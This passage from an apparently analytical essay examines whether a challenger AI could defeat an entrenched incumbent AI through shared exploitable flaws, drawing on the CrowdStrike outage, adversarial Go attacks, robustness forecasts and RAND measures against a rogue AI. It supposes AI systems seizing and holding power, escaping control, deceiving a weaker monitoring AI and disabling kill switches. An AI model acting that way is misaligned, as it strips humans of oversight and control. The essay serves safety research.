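share disabled = attack rate / (attack rate + repair rate) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 20%

Even if the challenger disabled every working system every day, only 56% would be out of action. But if it disabled only the original 20% a day and cut repairs to 5% a day, the share would rise to 80%. An exploit that disables whatever does the repairs therefore helps a challenger much more than one that does the same damage elsewhere.

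### Ten systems, one flaw

Suppose an incumbent has ten separate systems and can survive with any one of them, and an attack on each system has a 50% chance of working. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If all ten share the same flaw, so that the attack works on all of them or on none, the chance is 50%. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one shared flaw disables many components at once.

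The incumbent might need more than one working system to stay in power:

| Failures needed to defeat the incumbent | Chance if the systems are independent | Chance if they share the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.1% | 50% |
| At least eight | 5.5% | 50% |
| At least six | 38% | 50% |
| At least one | 99.9% | 50% |

Variety protects an incumbent only if its parts can replace each other. In the last row, each of the ten systems does an essential job that no other can do, so using ten different designs weakens the incumbent by giving the challenger ten separate chances.

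Real systems would fall between these extremes. If there is a 10% chance that all ten systems share the flaw and a 90% chance that they are independent, the chance of losing all ten is about 5%, roughly fifty times what it would be if they were certain to be independent. Adding another ninety systems would hardly reduce it, because nearly all of the risk comes from the shared flaw. An incumbent with thousands of copies might therefore be only slightly safer than one with ten.

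Systems can also fail together when their software is completely different, if they depend on the same power grid, network or login service.

### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the update was meant to gather information about possible new methods of attack. A bug in the program that checks such updates let the faulty file through. CrowdStrike had sent similar updates without trouble since March. It sent this one at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later.

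The failure affected only Windows computers that ran a recent version of CrowdStrike's software and were online during those 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Muffett's blog post with the same title points out that the Internet Worm of 1988 disabled a much larger share of the machines then connected, up to 6,000 of 60,000.

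But the share of machines affected is a poor measure of the damage. Microsoft said the effects were broad because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services. CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online* cites an insurance company's estimate that the failure would cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion. A challenger might likewise need to disable only a small part of an incumbent, if the rest depended on it.

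Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of those that had crashed still had to be repaired. According to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*, the remedy was to start the machine in safe mode, a basic version of Windows, and delete the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* says staff had to do this by hand on each computer unless they could automate it.

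Five days after the failure, more than 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that the figure was about 99% by 29 July. These percentages compare the number of installations online with the number before the update, so they probably include many computers that never crashed. The crashed machines may have recovered somewhat more slowly than the percentages suggest.

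At some organisations, the accident met the first two of the four conditions and kept some computers down for days. It did not prevent recovery, but no attacker was trying to. CrowdStrike, Microsoft and the other large cloud companies all worked on the repair. An attacker with the same access might have erased the computers' disks or attacked the people making the repairs.

Much of the repair also came from outside the failed machines, because a computer that can't start can't fix itself. Staff, who weren't vulnerable to the flaw in the Windows machines, went from one computer to the next. An incumbent that relied on copies of itself for repairs might have no such staff, and a flaw that disabled the other copies could also disable the ones meant to repair them. It would be much safer if it kept even a simple repair system of a different design.

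CrowdStrike's software was itself a defence, and it caused the failure because it could change millions of computers at once. An incumbent that repaired itself quickly would need a similar channel for changing many of its parts at once, and a challenger that took control of that channel could use it to spread an exploit.

Sending updates in stages reduces this risk. CrowdStrike already let customers keep its main software one or two versions behind, but the faulty file was a different type of update that reached them straight away. The company said afterwards that it would send this type to a small group of machines first. An incumbent that did the same would lose fewer systems to a bad update, but a good repair would also take longer to reach every system, and a challenger could keep using its exploit on those still waiting for the repair.

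### How alike an AI's parts would be

An AI's parts could easily be much more alike than the world's computers. Running another copy of a trained model costs far less than training a different one, so an incumbent would probably consist largely of copies. Even AIs from competing developers may resemble each other. Once one organisation has built a very capable system, others have good reason to build theirs in nearly the same way. They may also copy its method of alignment (the attempt to give an AI the goals its developers intend), because reusing a method that seems to have worked once is the cautious choice.

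The usual objection is that a second developer might skip alignment work if its AI performs tasks just as well without it. The two AIs could then have different goals but still share most of their flaws. A challenger aligned more carefully than the incumbent would benefit from this, since it could look for the incumbent's flaws in itself. But if the second developer copied everything, the challenger might have the same bad goals as the incumbent, in which case its victory would help nobody.

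An incumbent could vary its parts, but it might choose not to, because a differently trained AI might want different things and become a rival. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) discusses how an institution run by AIs could keep the same goals for millions of years. The institution could store its goals with error correction, so that random damage to the data would not alter them, and often reset its AIs to a well-tested state. It could also decide each important question by a majority vote among many AIs with slightly different backgrounds.

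A majority vote works well against random errors. If nine AIs each have an independent 10% chance of making a mistake, a majority will be wrong at the same time less than 0.1% of the time. But if a certain input causes all nine to make the same mistake, a challenger that knows the input can produce it on purpose. Resetting an AI to a tested state doesn't remove the flaw, because the tested state contains it too. The measures that protect an incumbent's goals from drifting could therefore make it easier to defeat with a single exploit.

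Forethought's main uncertainty about whether other actors could overthrow such an institution is cybersecurity, because a hack might cause worldwide problems that it wouldn't cause if power were less centralised. Forethought also notes that testers can't always produce the input that would reveal bad behaviour. For example, an AI could behave well until someone showed it the factors of a certain enormous number, which would be hard for testers to find but easy for the AI to check.

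The Go results give a rough idea of how much variety might help. The ring attacker won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero, so an incumbent that had both Leela Zero and KataGo, and needed only one of them to win, would have survived about 94% of such attacks. But the protection was uneven, as it is with diverse hosts in biology, because a skilled person beat both programs and the transformer had the same flaw. An incumbent that varied its design but trained every version the same way might gain much less than the calculation for independent systems suggests.

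### The case that even very strong AI stays exploitable

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that resistance to attack may continue to lag behind general ability, perhaps even in superintelligent systems. As of March 2023, its authors knew of no machine learning system solving a non-trivial problem that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Progress in machine learning helps both attackers and defenders, so they find it natural to expect a fixed balance between the two. An AI built in 2040 would probably resist attacks from 2020 but might still be vulnerable to attacks from 2039.

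Resistance also reduces performance. The FAR.AI essay gives the example of DensePure, the leading image classifier in 2022 among those with mathematically guaranteed resistance to small changes in a picture. It labelled 84% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 91% for the best unprotected classifier. Unprotected classifiers had reached 84% four years earlier. If the same trade-off applies to more general AI, the most capable system at any time may be unusually vulnerable, because its developers didn't sacrifice any ability for protection. An incumbent that had won power by being the most capable would then be a promising target.

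High intelligence may not be enough protection either, since cults still manipulate people, who evolved among others trying to deceive them.

The authors gave their own probabilities for when someone would solve the problem, in the sense that attackers could no longer practically exploit AI systems to cause catastrophes:

| When someone solves the problem | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
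| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

By these figures, there is an 80% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale, will at first be open to catastrophic attacks. The figures are personal judgements and more than three years old. Later work on KataGo gives some support to the pessimistic side, since every repaired network the researchers attacked was beaten by a new exploit.

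Even the 35% for "never" is not the chance that a weaker AI would win, because a catastrophic attack might need a government's resources, and an incumbent could suffer a catastrophe and still recover before anyone replaced it.

### The case that an incumbent repairs itself or wins on resources

Defenders have won a similar contest in cryptography. For decades, codebreakers defeated one cipher after another. In 1999 attackers broke DES, a cipher introduced in 1975, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor AES, adopted in 2001, has survived intense study, and experts still considered it secure in practice when the FAR.AI essay came out. A way to make AI robust might similarly be hard to find but very hard to defeat once found.

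An advanced AI could also do much of the robustness research itself. If robustness is achievable in practice, a self-improving AI would probably reach it eventually, and a challenger could win only before then. The FAR.AI essay predicts that spending on robustness will rise enormously once much of the world economy depends on AI, perhaps to the level of a nation's defence budget. An incumbent AI that knew its survival was at stake would have at least as strong a reason to spend.

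Cryptography is an encouraging example for the incumbent, but the problem it solves is unusually well defined. A cipher does one job, and its designers can say exactly what would count as breaking it. An incumbent has to deal with the whole world, and nobody can list in advance every situation in which it must avoid a serious mistake. A secure cipher can also run on an insecure computer.

A second argument for the incumbent applies even if a later AI matches its technology. An AI that controls industry and security forces could expand for years, eventually into space, before the challenger arrives. By then, its advantage in resources would be overwhelming. A defender with far more resources would very probably have already found any software flaw that the attacker could discover. If some technology let a small group destroy a far larger civilisation, the larger one would presumably learn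 of it first and could stop others from developing it.

The claim about software flaws is strong if the two sides search in similar ways. Suppose each search has a 50% chance of finding a given flaw, and the incumbent runs 100 independent searches for every one the challenger runs. The chance that the incumbent misses the flaw is 0.5^100, which is effectively zero. But if there is also a 10% chance that the incumbent's methods can't detect this kind of flaw at all, no amount of extra searching with them will bring its chance of missing the flaw below 10%. KataGo's self-play had this limitation with the ring.

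If the incumbent also trained exploiters and searched for its own weaknesses in as many other ways as possible, the challenger would need a method that the incumbent, with far more money and time, never thought to try.

One objection to the argument from resources is that people may not let an AI expand so far. An aligned AI would have to respect their fears, and it might take decades to persuade voters that an industrial empire in space was a good idea. This would slow an aligned incumbent but not a misaligned one, which wouldn't ask for permission. A more relevant doubt is whether an AI that could take power could also build a vast industry soon afterwards. If not, the gap in resources might stay small for a long time.

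Forethought makes a similar case in more detail. An institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could keep copies of everything it needed around the world, so only a worldwide disaster could destroy it. Its loyal AIs could outnumber everyone else and watch anyone who might be a threat. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and the price was likely to fall. A rebellion would probably take many suspicious steps, giving the institution many chances to notice it.

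This argument starts from an institution that is already dominant, so it has little bearing on an incumbent that still has rivals or depends on power stations and chip factories it doesn't fully control. A challenger would therefore have its best chance early. Suppose it has a 9% chance of winning now, and that each year of preparation would double its chance while the incumbent's growth and repairs divided it by three. The challenger would have a 6% chance next year and 4% the year after, so it would do better to attack at once, even though it would probably fail.

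### Proposals to use AI against a rogue AI

Vermeer (2025) examined three emergency measures against an AI that had escaped human control, spread around the world and become an imminent threat to humanity. His paper for the American research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, covers only measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. This excludes simpler ones such as cutting the power to a data centre.

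Two of the measures attack things that all the copies of an AI depend on, whatever software they run. The first is to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal walls would reduce the pulse inside to a tenth of its strength, so many data centres might survive while power grids failed. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

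The second measure is to shut down the internet. The United States could try to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since American organisations run nine of its twelve groups of central servers. But other computers keep copies of the records, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Disconnecting the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and key undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 cables, as well as satellites and private networks. A shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it from each computer without using the internet to coordinate.

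The third measure is closest to the idea of a challenger. Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised AI that could spread from computer to computer. "Digital vermin" would use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would need to change themselves fast enough to keep the rogue AI from deleting them. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete copies of the rogue AI.

Both would have to be good at breaking into computers and able to compete with a very capable opponent. Vermeer doubts that people could keep control of a hunter/killer AI that was free enough to win, because the restrictions that kept it safe might also make it lose. The hunter's main advantage would be hardware, since it could use entire data centres while a rogue AI might have to steal processing power from scattered devices.

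Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that this makes prevention more important. He considers specialised AI more promising than the other two measures, but highly speculative. He suggests combining the measures, with nuclear explosions only as a last resort.

His scenario is easier for the defenders in one important way, because the US government still has its weapons, its data centres and some influence over the companies that run the internet. An entrenched incumbent would probably control all of these. But Vermeer asked for measures that would work worldwide and at short notice. A challenger with years to prepare could look for a particular flaw in the incumbent's design, a possibility that his three measures don't cover.

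### When each side can exploit the other

The challenger would have flaws too. The program that beat KataGo lost easily to a Go novice, and an incumbent could use far more computation than the challenger could to train its own attacker against it. Vermeer raises the same problem with digital vermin, whose designers would ideally include a kill switch so that people could remove them after the emergency. The rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

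The FAR.AI essay is mostly about strong AIs exploiting weaker ones. Many plans for aligning an advanced AI use a second AI to check its work or score its answers during training. If the advanced AI earns a reward whenever the second AI approves, training will favour anything that fools the second AI, including tricks that nobody intended. The essay rates this risk as high for several popular methods. An incumbent might similarly learn to deceive a weaker AI meant to watch it.

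Rival AIs might also cooperate against the incumbent if they feared it was about to become unbeatable. Each could take over some of the incumbent's hardware while the others kept it busy. But they would have reason to betray each other as soon as the incumbent was gone, or earlier if it offered one of them a better deal.

If no AI can make itself secure, the FAR.AI essay predicts a volatile situation. AIs might exploit each other constantly, or hold back because each could badly damage the other. They might also agree to change themselves so that they can't attack, though this would be hard to verify. A challenger with a good exploit might then gain more by threatening to use it than by using it. It would have to make the threat convincing without revealing the flaw, because the incumbent could repair a flaw it knew about.

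Deterrence of this kind is less stable than nuclear deterrence, because more actors can take part and it is hard to tell who attacked. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, identifying the attacker proved key to shaping the international response. A challenger that could hide its identity would have less to fear from retaliation, but the incumbent might then retaliate against every possible attacker.

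If the two AIs shared a flaw, the challenger would have to fix its own copy before attacking, because an incumbent that survived the first attempt could study the exploit and use it against the challenger. The history of the ring attacks suggests that fixing such a flaw could be much harder than finding it.
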